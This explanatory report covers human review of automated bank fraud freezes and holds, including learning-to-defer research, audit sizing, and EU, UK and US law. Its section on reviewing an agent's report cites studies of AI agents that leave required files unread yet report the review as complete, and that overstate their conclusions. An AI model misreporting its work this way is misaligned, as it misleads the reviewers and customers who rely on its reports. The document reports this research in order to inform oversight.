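A bank could use a model to predict whether the software or a particular analyst is more likely to be right about a case, instead of giving every analyst the same mix of alerts. Researchers call this learning to defer. It requires records of many people's decisions, which banks rarely publish, so most research applying it to fraud uses simulated analysts.

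Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, created 50 synthetic analysts with different strengths and biases and had them review applications to open a bank account. The study counted each missed fraud as a loss of 1 and each wrongly refused applicant as a loss of about one-nineteenth. Software alone had a loss of 918. When the software refused the most suspicious 5 per cent of applications and sent the next most suspicious to analysts at random, the loss fell to between 746 and 768. With analysts who relied heavily on the software's score, the loss was about 815, so their reliance removed more than a third of the benefit of having reviewers.

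Matching cases to analysts in a mixed team gave losses of 765 to 790, worse than random assignment, perhaps because the data contained too few frauds to show who was good at spotting them. The software alone wrongly refused older applicants about three times as often as younger ones. Assigning cases to a mixed team at random widened this gap slightly, but matching them to analysts narrowed it a little in some tests.

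*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a successor method that performed better. It predicts each analyst's errors, then finds the best way to share out the cases without exceeding anyone's workload. With teams of nine synthetic analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) trains its system on simulated people who make more mistakes as they tire. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a system that also chooses which extra evidence to obtain. In its banking example, which is only an illustration, the system chooses between the account's recent transactions and a report on the device. The second approach seems more promising for preventing wrongful freezes, because the choice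 of reviewer matters less when the reviewer has the right evidence. But none of these systems has been shown to work with real fraud analysts.

### Reviewing an agent's report

When an AI agent investigates first, the reviewer receives a written case instead of a score. There is little evidence on how well people review these cases. Gabani writes that Co-Investigator AI and the FAA both still need controlled tests of reviewers' performance, among other evidence. Sharma didn't test the agent's explanations on fraud analysts.

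Research on other tasks suggests that agents' reports can mislead a careful reader. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of these runs ended in a report that either described the review as complete or didn't mention the gap. A bank employee who reads that an agent has checked a customer's full history can't tell from the report whether it did.

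Agents can also overstate their findings. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) tested models on 64 investigations, including medical cases and software failures. GPT-6 Sol overstated its conclusions 5 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 55 per cent, and the small model Qwen3.5-9B 81 per cent. A reviewer who has learned to trust an agent running on one model could therefore be badly misled after the bank switches to another.

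*Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies that it is hard to help people judge a system that is usually right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends having reviewers form their own view from the original records before they see the agent's verdict, and requiring them to give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with it. Both steps take time, which can cancel out the time that an AI-written draft saves, as Naik and colleagues found. A bank that expects agents' reports to shorten reviews may be relying on reviewers not to check the reports.

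### Four ways to arrange review

Suppose the imaginary bank's software proposes to freeze 500 of the 10,799 accounts flagged in a day and to hold the payments in the other cases. Of these freezes, 200 would be wrongful. A review takes ten minutes, and reviewers correctly identify 80 per cent of the innocent customers.

| Design | Cases reviewed per day | Analysts at work | Wrongful freezes caught | When the customer benefits |
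|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior review of every restriction | 10,799 | 257 | 160 | Before the freeze |
| Prior review of freezes only | 500 | 12 | 160 | Before the freeze |
| Later review of every freeze | 500 | 12, including at night | 160 | Within four hours |
| Random audit of one freeze in ten | 50 | 1 or 2 | 16 | After the audit |

Reviewing every restriction in advance requires 245 more analysts but doesn't catch any more wrongful freezes. It also can't prevent holds, because a payment waiting for an analyst is already on hold. The extra analysts could only make holds shorter.

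Reviewing a freeze before imposing it works if the bank can protect the money in the meantime, for example by holding every payment ordered from an unfamiliar phone. In the earlier examples, a hold costs an innocent customer £20, a freeze lifted within four hours £40, and a long freeze £300. Compared with a long freeze, prior review spares each of the 160 customers £280 of harm, and later review spares them £260. The difference is small, so if holds can't protect the account, an immediate freeze is a reasonable alternative as long as the review takes about four hours and not a whole weekend.

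Reviewers can also clear criminals by mistake, and a few such errors can outweigh the benefit of review. Prior review prevents about £45,000 of harm a day. If each account contains £5,000, as in the Friday night example, wrongly clearing nine of the 300 real criminals would cancel that out. That is an error rate of 3 per cent, whereas the analysts in the 2022 experiment missed half the fraud when they spent about a minute on each case. They were judging uncertain payments rather than strong evidence of a takeover, so they would presumably do better on freezes, but a quick look is unlikely to keep the error rate below 3 per cent.

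A random audit catches few wrongful freezes, but it can show the bank that its software is making too many. After two days, reviewers would have checked 100 freezes and found about 32 to be wrongful. The bank could then raise the threshold for freezing an account and prevent many more wrongful freezes.

### How many cases to audit

If a bank audits n randomly chosen freezes and finds no mistakes, it can be confident that the share of wrongful freezes is below a limit α, with a probability δ of being wrong, when

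n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of freezes are wrongful, the bank needs to audit 59 freezes and find none wrongful. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 per cent are wrongful, it needs to audit 299 with the same result. The auditor has to establish what happened, which usually means hearing from the customer, because a second reading of the same file could repeat the first reader's mistake.

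Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, uses random audits to decide what software may do on its own. The software may approve or block payments only in score ranges where recent audits found few enough mistakes. Everything else goes to an analyst. Deng tested this on past online shopping, card and cryptocurrency transactions, using simulated audits.

On one day in the shopping data, the software approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments, sent 490 to analysts and blocked none. Random audits added 308 reviews, bringing the total to 798, or 24 per cent of payments. Over the whole test, analysts had to review 27 per cent of shopping payments when the audit rate was 5 per cent, 23 per cent when it was 10 per cent, and 38 per cent when it was 30 per cent. The 5 per cent rate produced too little evidence to automate much, while at 30 per cent the audits themselves took up too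 much time.

The procedure authorised automatic blocking only in the cryptocurrency data. In the shopping and card data, the audits never provided enough evidence that at least 95 per cent of the blocked payments would be fraudulent. It was therefore much easier to justify letting software approve payments than letting it block them. A short hold can be worthwhile even when far more than 5 per cent of the held payments are legitimate, but 5 per cent seems a sensible limit for a long freeze.

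Deng also proves that no audit can guarantee today's error rate without some assumption about how quickly fraud changes. Slow audit results make such a guarantee harder. In the card data, with one payment in ten audited, the evidence supported some automatic action 25 per cent of the time when results were immediate, but only 3 per cent when they took seven hours.

### The case for leaving people out

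Software can act within the ten seconds allowed for an instant payment. Unlike human analysts, it doesn't tire, and it treats identical cases the same way. In the 2021 experiment, pairs of analysts agreed on 77 per cent of the payments they both reviewed when they saw only the data, and on 63 per cent when they also saw the score, although there were very few such payments.

Human review can also add wrongful refusals. In the simulation by Zeimarani and colleagues, a bank with enough staff wrongly refused about 404 legitimate payments in 20 days, 361 through analysts' decisions and 43 through the automatic rule. Halving the staff cut the total to 127, because fewer payments reached a person. The comparison favours the software, which refused only the highest-scoring payments and left the harder ones to analysts. The analysts' figure also depends on the researchers' assumption that analysts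 wrongly refuse 3 per cent of the legitimate payments they review.

Consistency is an advantage only if the software is right. Bank of America's filter applied the same three indicators to everyone and wrongly refused about 188,000 reports. A varied group of reviewers would also have made mistakes, but probably not the same one every time.

Another argument for human review, that a person can be held accountable for the decision, is weak if the analyst had 51 seconds to make it and a quota to meet. The bank designed the process, and blaming the analyst for a wrongful freeze could make the bank less likely to fix it.

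The strongest reason to involve people is that they can deal with circumstances the records don't explain. A customer may have just sold a house, or may be receiving money for a relative's funeral. Software trained on few such cases will classify the payment as unusual. An analyst who looks only at the same data probably will too, but talking to the customer adds new information. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the score did so little to reduce costly errors because it was based on signals the analysts already used.

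An AI agent can have some of these conversations, including at 2 a.m. when no analyst is available. But an employee can accept an unusual document, call a solicitor, or decide that a frightened customer's muddled answers are honest. These abilities matter most for freezes, which are also the restrictions a bank has the resources to review.

### What a reviewer needs

To be useful, a reviewer needs to see the original records and the customer's explanation as well as the agent's report. The reviewer also needs to know which records the agent didn't open. Ordinary software can list these from the agent's log.

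If a bank allots ten minutes per case, analysts must actually get that time. When the queue grows, the bank should raise the threshold for alerts or bring in more staff before it asks analysts to work faster. It should also avoid judging analysts mainly on speed, since that discourages them from calling the customer.

A reviewer with authority can lift an account freeze, replace it with a hold or release money for rent, with no more paperwork than confirming the freeze requires. Someone who can only approve the software's proposal or send it to a manager will soon tend to approve it, because that is easier.

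Reviewers also need to find out how their cases turned out. If an analyst freezes an innocent customer's account and another team lifts the freeze three weeks later, the analyst may never learn of the mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing automated systems weakens the skills that oversight requires. Banks could counter this by having analysts investigate some cases without an agent's report.

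The share of freezes that reviewers overturn is a poor measure of how well they catch wrongful ones. If they overturn 1 per cent, the software may make few mistakes, or the reviewers may be approving its decisions without checking them. A bank can test the reviewers by adding past cases with known outcomes to the queue, including some wrongful freezes, and counting how many of those they catch.

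## What European and British law requires

How European Union law treats an account freeze depends largely on whether a human had a real say in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

Lawyers used to disagree about whether people had to invoke this right before it applied. Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that the EU's Court of Justice settled the question in December 2023 by treating Article 22 as a ban with exceptions. A bank that freezes accounts automatically therefore has to show that the ban doesn't cover the freeze or that an exception applies, even if no customer has objected.

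### When a person's approval counts

If software freezes the customer's account straight after the Friday night login and an analyst first opens the case on Monday, the decision was solely automated because no employee took part in it. This would still be true if an AI agent had investigated for ten minutes before the freeze. Article 22 can also apply to very simple software. In 2019 the Finnish data protection authority applied it to a lender's fixed rule that rejected applicants because of their age.

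A decision can count as solely automated even when a person formally made it. The 2023 ruling concerned a consumer who was refused credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, according to Thomas Helbing's legal commentary *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid the ban by having a person formally issue a decision that the score had largely determined.

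Banks also buy fraud scores from outside companies. If a bank freezes nearly every account that scores above 0.95, the supplier's scoring may well itself be an automated decision. The SCHUFA ruling refers to starting, carrying out or ending a contract, and a freeze arguably affects how the bank carries out its contract with the customer. The same reasoning should apply when a bank's own model produces the score and its own analyst approves the freeze. But the court did not specify how often a person must depart from the score.

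Portugal's data protection authority considered a similar arrangement in 2021. A university planned to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored how likely each was to be cheating. Professors would decide whether to investigate, but they had no guidance on interpreting the scores. The authority concluded that professors might routinely confirm the software's findings. A fraud analyst who sees a score of 0.97 but has no criteria for disagreeing with it is in much the same position.

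In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case in which Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts after its software detected possible fraud. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the lower court's ruling, describes a process that formally required two employees to agree before a driver lost access.

The appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' work was much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team spoke to suspended drivers before making a final decision. Three of the four drivers won on this point. The fourth lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains.

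A bank in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewers did in each case. Records showing that analysts contacted customers and sometimes rejected the software's proposal would help the bank, while an approval entered four seconds after the analyst opened the file would probably hurt it.

In the case closest to ordinary banking, a court in The Hague ruled for Bunq, a Dutch online bank that had blocked a customer's account after an algorithm flagged one of the customer's payments. The alert led the bank to make the extra checks that money-laundering law requires. The court found no automated decision-making, even though the algorithm had raised the alert without human involvement, according to A&O Shearman's *Dutch The Hague court upholds Bunq's decision in GDPR data access case*. The ruling helps banks whose software only raises alerts, but not those whose software restricts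 accounts itself.

It is still unclear when an alert counts as a decision. In related appeals against Uber and its competitor Ola, the Amsterdam court treated even calculating a "fraud probability score" as an automated decision, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*. This gave drivers a right to know the logic behind such scores.

Some scholars want a stricter test than the courts have applied. Mike cites an argument that a decision is solely automated unless the company can prove that a person intervened in the individual case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Read literally, this test would not count a review by an analyst who studied a case carefully and correctly confirmed the freeze. A better test is whether the analyst had the information, time and authority to decide otherwise.

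### Whether a brief hold is significant

A freeze on someone's only account almost certainly has a significant effect, because it can stop them buying food or paying rent. Holds are harder to classify. EU data protection authorities still use guidelines they adopted in 2017 to judge whether an effect is significant. The factors are whether the decision substantially affects a person's circumstances or choices, whether its effects last, and whether it excludes the person from something.

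Under those criteria, a four-hour hold on a £500 transfer would usually fall outside Article 22. The same hold could fall within it if the money were a house deposit due that afternoon, and the bank's software might not have that information. The table applies the criteria to each kind of restriction. Courts have ruled on few such cases, so the table gives only the likely answers.

| Automatic restriction | Significant effect? | What could change the answer |
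|---|---|---|
| Declined card payment | Usually not | The customer has no other way to pay for something essential |
| Four-hour hold on one payment | Usually not | The payment is large and due that day |
| Block | Depends on how long it lasts | The customer can't complete the identity check |
| Freeze | Yes, if it covers money the customer needs | The account is rarely used and the freeze lasts minutes |
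| Closure | Yes | Very little |

Mike distinguishes losing one transaction from a lasting change in how a system treats someone. A single declined payment usually affects nothing else, but a label such as "suspected mule" can lead to further restrictions for months, possibly at several banks. Applying the label may therefore be a significant decision even before anyone freezes the account.

In Mike's reading of the case law, small automated steps can also add up to a significant effect. An agent that kept renewing a four-hour hold on the same money would therefore not be exempt from Article 22 just because each hold was short. The same may be true of software that held a customer's wages every month.

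### Contract, law or consent

When Article 22 covers a restriction, the bank needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the customer, EU or national law authorises it, or the customer has given explicit consent.

A bank will struggle to show that automatically freezing a customer's card and standing orders was necessary for the contract if holding every payment from the unfamiliar phone would have protected the money. It might argue that it can't run an account safely without automatic freezes. That argument is stronger when software has ten seconds to accept or refuse an instant payment, but the time limit only justifies refusing the payment.

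The Future of Privacy Forum's *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), a review of European cases, concludes that lenders can use the contract exception for credit scoring only if they rely on relevant information. By the same logic, a bank would have trouble defending a freeze based largely on the customer's age or neighbourhood.

Authorisation by law looks more promising, because the GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention as an example of what such a law might cover. But the law must contain suitable safeguards for the customer. Many rules that require banks to watch for fraud or money laundering don't mention automated decisions. A general duty to stop suspicious payments may not authorise software to freeze a whole account without human review.

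Consent is the weakest legal basis for automatic freezes. It has to be freely given, which is doubtful if nobody can open an account without agreeing to the freezes. Customers can also withdraw it, and criminals would do so to avoid being frozen. Spain's data protection authority fined CaixaBank €6 million in 2021, partly because the bank had bundled consent to customer profiling with other things. The authority didn't find a breach of Article 22, because employees used their own judgement in credit and pricing decisions.

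The exceptions are even narrower for sensitive data. An automated decision can't normally use information about health, religion or trade union membership, or biometric data that identifies someone, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Payment records can easily reveal which church or clinic a customer attends, so an agent with access to a full payment history could break this rule by accident.

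### Whether later review is enough

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the bank must let the customer give their side, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Later review can meet these duties, but it can't make a decision lawful if no exception applied. If software freezes an account on Friday without a legal basis, the freeze is a breach even if an analyst lifts it on Monday.

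A bank can therefore lawfully freeze an account in two ways. An employee can genuinely decide before the freeze starts, or software can impose it under an exception, with a person available afterwards.

Many customers won't ask for human intervention. In a 2026 survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

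The customer also needs to know enough about the decision to contest it. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, a February 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain intelligibly how it used a person's data. A company can't refuse just by citing trade secrets, because a court or regulator has to weigh them against the person's rights.

Sweden's data protection authority had gone further in a 2022 decision against Klarna, a bank that used automated credit and fraud checks. According to Mike, Klarna had to disclose the circumstances that would always lead to a refusal, as well as the types of data it used. A more precise list of those circumstances would make it easier for criminals to avoid detection.

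EU countries can limit the right to an explanation in order to prevent crime, and tipping-off laws sometimes forbid banks from giving one. But in ordinary cases, a bank can name the warning signs without disclosing its scoring formula or threshold.

### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. CNA, carrying a Reuters report, describes the fine as the second-largest so far under the GDPR. Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking needless detours to raise fares or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete.

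Uber also suspended drivers with low ratings and, according to the authority, permanently deactivated some of them automatically. The authority found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators.

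Uber argues that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that a person reviewed each case before any permanent deactivation for fraud. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It also considers the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, who are the closest parallel to bank customers.

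The Dutch authority was not persuaded by the argument that the suspensions were brief. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that the temporary fraud suspensions counted as automated decisions because no person took part in them. They had a significant effect because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human being should have looked at the decisions first, so Uber's later review came too late.

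But the two regulators' summaries don't give a minimum length for a suspension to count, or explain how the authority dealt with the exceptions, so the status of a ten-minute suspension is unclear.

Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final ruling. Large privacy fines are often challenged or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis in which close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge.

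### How far a ride-hailing case applies to banks

A bank that freezes accounts automatically and reviews them later does much the same as Uber did. The effect on the customer may be worse, because freezing a current account may cut off all their money at once, whereas a suspended driver can still spend past earnings and perhaps drive for a competitor.

The differences between banks and Uber mostly concern the exceptions. A needless detour costs a passenger a few euros, which Uber could refund after speaking to the driver. A fraudster who takes over an account can empty it within minutes, and a freeze protects the customer even though it inconveniences them. Banks also have legal duties to monitor payments and prevent money laundering, so they can argue more strongly than Uber that the law authorises them to act.

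That claim is strongest for a short, narrow restriction when no employee could have acted in time. It is much weaker for a freeze that lasts all weekend because the bank has no analysts on duty. The Dutch decision should also worry banks that automatically freeze suspected mule accounts, because the customer is the suspect in those cases, as the Uber drivers were.

Earlier cost comparisons favoured an immediate freeze, with review within four hours, if holds couldn't protect the money. Under EU law, the freeze must still fall within an exception, and the comparisons would mainly help the bank argue that the freeze was necessary.

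EU law may become more permissive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could rely on automation even if a person could have made the same decision. PPC Land points out that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text.

### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

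The EU Artificial Intelligence Act places additional duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, most of which it lists in Annex III. Point 5(b) of the annex covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

The rest of point 5 covers areas such as public benefits, insurance and emergency calls. It doesn't list freezing a bank account, so a system that handles only fraud would probably fall outside point 5 even without the exception. The exception matters most for software that handles both fraud and credit.

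The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would exclude a system from the high-risk category if its main purpose is detecting fraud, according to *High-Risk AI in Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. Systems that look for money laundering would normally fall outside the category too, unless they also assess creditworthiness.

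Whether an agent is classified as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider states in the instructions, technical documents and advertising. Suppose a company sells one AI agent to investigate fraud, set credit limits and answer questions about loans. If fraud detection isn't clearly its main purpose, the whole agent could be high-risk. Selling a separate agent for fraud would avoid this, even if a bank used both agents on the same customers.

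The exception frees fraud-detection systems from the Act's human-oversight duties for high-risk systems. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them, and the companies that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Software that refuses someone a £500 loan will therefore need human oversight under the Act, but software that freezes the same person's wages generally won't. The Act's right to an explanation is also limited to high-risk systems.

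Article 22 of the GDPR has no such exception, so it remains the main protection for the customer with the frozen wages. The AI Act regulates how a system is built and supervised in general, while the GDPR applies to the decision about one person.

The high-risk duties haven't started in any case. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes the law's other changes.

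Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A lifelike voice agent that calls a customer about a suspicious payment should therefore identify itself as AI, which may make some customers more likely to hang up.

### Blocking and monitoring under EU payment law

Under the EU's current payment directive, a bank may block a card or other means of payment over security concerns or suspected fraud if its contract with the customer allows it. The bank must tell the customer beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless telling them would compromise security or break another law. Once the reason for the block has gone, the bank must unblock or replace the card.

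These rules don't require a person to approve the block. They do make it hard for a bank to justify not notifying the customer, since software that can block a card in a second can usually send a message almost as quickly. They help customers less when their money is frozen, because they cover the means of payment rather than the balance.

A new Payment Services Regulation will expand banks' duties. It will apply directly in every EU country and cover fraud prevention and customers' rights, according to PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026). Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that the regulation strengthens the rules on monitoring payments, including real-time monitoring of instant transfers.

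The regulation also changes who pays when monitoring fails. Finologee, which sells software to financial firms, says that monitoring failures will directly trigger liability and that the recipient's bank will help intercept suspicious funds. Banks would have incentives similar to those under Britain's refund rules.

Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era* says banks will have to block suspicious payments in defined circumstances and consider signals such as an unfamiliar device, remote-access software, or a phone call during the banking session. The article is a secondary account, and the regulation's precise wording will matter. A clear duty to block certain payments would help a bank argue that the law authorises an automated decision, but it wouldn't necessarily authorise freezing the account.

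EU governments and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on the regulation in November 2025. The Parliament's economic committee approved it on 5 May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). After committee approval, such a law still needs formal adoption and publication. Most of its rules apply 21 months after it enters into force, so banks won't have to follow them before 2028.

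The European Banking Authority will provide much of the detail in standards and guidelines, which are due between 9 and 21 months after the regulation enters into force, according to Finologee. The last of them could therefore arrive just as banks have to start complying.

### Britain's more permissive approach

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The biggest change is that a company can now base a significant automated decision on its "legitimate interests", meaning a purpose of its own that the customer's interests don't outweigh. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's three narrower exceptions.

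Preventing fraud is a legitimate interest, so a British bank can more easily justify a freeze without prior review. It must still tell the customer about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Mills & Reeve warn that Uber's process wouldn't necessarily have been legal in Britain. A bank whose customers can't reach anyone with the power to lift a freeze would have a similar problem.

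The Act also created a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including crime prevention, for which companies don't have to weigh their purpose against the effect on the person. Banks can't use this exemption for significant decisions made solely by software, so they still have to weigh the two, and they should take into account the less harmful alternatives to a freeze. Tighter conditions apply when an automated decision uses sensitive data, such as health information.

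Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Fraud scoring is a form of profiling, so a bank that relies heavily on scores will need better evidence of what its analysts contributed.

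The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that human reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the software's recommendation. They should also weigh all the available data and other relevant factors rather than routinely apply the software's result. The ICO wrote this for the old Article 22, but it is still a useful guide to the word "meaningful". An analyst who sees only an agent's summary would probably fall short of this standard, because the summary may leave out some of the data.

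The new articles don't set a deadline for human intervention, so a review after three weeks might formally comply with them, even though it would come too late for a customer who had missed a rent payment.

### Delayed payments and closed accounts

British law normally requires a payment in sterling to reach the recipient's bank by the end of the next business day. A four-hour hold usually fits within that limit, so the bank needs no special power to impose one.

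Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. They may use the extra time only to contact the customer or others, such as the police, when deciding whether to make the payment. If an order arrives on a Monday, the bank must have its grounds by the end of Tuesday and can delay the payment until the end of Friday.

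The bank must also tell the customer by the end of Tuesday that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from them, unless that would be unlawful. It has to cover any interest or charges the delay causes the customer. The bank therefore bears part of the cost of a mistaken hold, though this requirement wouldn't cover hours on the phone or the collapse of a house sale.

The power suits authorised payment scams. It doesn't cover a customer the bank suspects of knowingly acting as a money mule, and it doesn't allow the bank to freeze the rest of the account.

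Software can start the delay, but a fraud score alone may be a weak legal basis for it. In the earlier cost example, a 3.8 per cent probability of fraud justified a short hold on £500. Before extending that hold to four days, the bank would need grounds it could explain to the customer. An agent could help by recording those grounds, for example that this was the customer's first payment to an account other customers had reported.

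For contracts made since 28 April 2026, a British bank must generally give 90 days' notice before closing an account and explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them. Some cases of suspected crime are exempt, and the bank doesn't have to give an explanation that would be unlawful.

The longer notice period gives little protection to a customer whose account is already frozen, because a freeze doesn't end the contract. A bank could freeze an account one day and give notice the next, and the customer might spend most of the 90 days without access to the money. Complaining to the Financial Ombudsman Service about the freeze would probably help more than relying on the notice rules.

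### The Financial Conduct Authority and AI agents

The Financial Conduct Authority has so far preferred to apply its existing rules to AI, and in 2025 it said it had no plans for extra AI regulations. The most relevant existing rule is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm.

This duty applies whether an employee, a scoring model or an AI agent freezes the account. A bank that lets an agent freeze accounts on Friday night can foresee that some owners will be innocent and will need money before Monday, so it should give them a way to get help over the weekend. The duty doesn't require help to come from a person, but an agent that can only repeat that the account is under review wouldn't be much use.

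The authority also holds named senior managers responsible for the parts of a bank they run. They can't pass that responsibility to the agent or to the company that supplied it. If an agent freezes thousands of accounts by mistake, the authority can ask the responsible manager to explain who set the agent's limits, who tested it and why nobody stopped it sooner.

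## What the rules require in the United States and other countries

No general federal rule in the United States requires a person to review a case before a bank restricts an account, and federal law has no counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank may let a fixed rule, a scoring model or an AI agent freeze the money. Federal law does regulate some of the consequences, such as unreasonable harm to customers, badly handled theft reports and long delays on deposits.

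The rule closest to requiring human review applies to stockbrokers. FINRA, the industry body that supervises American brokerage firms, lets them hold payments and trades if they reasonably believe someone is exploiting a customer who is 65 or older or has a mental or physical impairment. Only staff in supervisory, compliance or legal roles may place a hold, and the firm must notify the customer within two business days. The hold ends after 15 business days unless the firm has grounds to extend it. Some states have laws on holding older people's bank payments, but no federal rule sets similar limits for banks.

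### The ban on unfair practices

The Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010 forbids unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh the injury

A freeze that leaves people without rent money clearly counts as substantial injury, and even small losses can qualify if they affect many customers. Customers also cannot reasonably avoid a freeze that software imposes without warning. It is usually harder to judge whether the benefits outweigh the injury, because stopping fraud is a real benefit.

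That question is close to the earlier cost comparison with everyone's costs included. On those figures, holding every flagged payment at the imaginary bank would probably be fair, and freezing every flagged account probably unfair. Under the test, a bank has to count harm that it could otherwise ignore. But a regulator has to find out how large the harm is, and banks don't publish the figures.

*The Bureau Has Been Busy* (2022), from the credit union trade body NAFCU, summarises how the CFPB applied the law to Bank of America. The bureau found it unfair to refuse fraud reports and freeze accounts based solely on the filter's results, and to obstruct customers who were trying to report a theft. The law doesn't require human review, and an employee's approval probably wouldn't have been enough to make these freezes lawful, despite the word "solely". The CFPB also objected to freezes at Wells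 Fargo, where employees reviewed flagged accounts.

### Deadlines for investigating a theft

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, applies when a customer reports an error such as a payment they didn't authorise. The bank has 10 business days to investigate. If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 days from the report, but it must first provisionally credit the disputed money and let the customer use it. The 45-day limit rises to 90 days for debit card purchases in shops, transfers from abroad and accounts that are less than 30 days old. For those new accounts, the initial 10 business days become 20.

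The bank must correct an error within one business day of finding it. If it decides there was no error, it must explain why in writing and, on request, provide the documents it relied on.

The regulation does not require a human investigator. An AI agent that examined the withdrawal, the customer's usual spending and the device records might well satisfy it. Bank of America's filter, by contrast, checked only three indicators. The bank would still need to confirm that the agent had opened the records, because agents often leave files unread without reporting it.

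Regulation E protects customers much less when the problem is the restriction itself. A freeze isn't one of the errors it lists, so complaining about a freeze doesn't start the 10-day investigation period. The regulation does make some freezes hard to justify, because a customer can't use a provisional credit in a frozen account. Separately, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable for harm if it fails to make a transfer that the customer properly ordered. But that duty is subject to the account's terms, and banks commonly reserve the right to refuse suspicious payments.

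Regulation E does not cover authorised payment scams because the customer made the payment. American banks therefore have less reason than British ones to stop scams or to hold legitimate payments that look like them.

### Holds on cheques

Regulation CC sets deadlines for banks to make deposits available. An electronic payment such as wages must be available by the next business day, and most cheques by the second. A bank may hold a cheque for longer in cases the regulation lists, for example if the customer deposits more than $6,725 in cheques in one day or the bank has reasonable cause to doubt that the cheque will be paid. The total delay is then normally up to seven business days. The bank must tell the customer the reason and the date when the money will be available.

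"Reasonable cause" means facts that would give a reasonable person a well-grounded belief that the cheque won't be paid. A bank can't base that belief solely on the type of cheque or the type of person depositing it. An unexplained high fraud score may therefore not be enough, especially if it mostly reflects which group the customer belongs to.

If Wells Fargo had held only the suspicious cheques, these limits would have governed how long it could hold them. They don't cover a freeze on money already in the account, so the deadline for a freeze is looser even though a freeze is the more severe restriction.

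### Federal guidance that leaves out AI agents

In April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced their 15-year-old guidance on the risks of models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the new version covers testing, validation, monitoring and software from outside suppliers. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. The agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of both.

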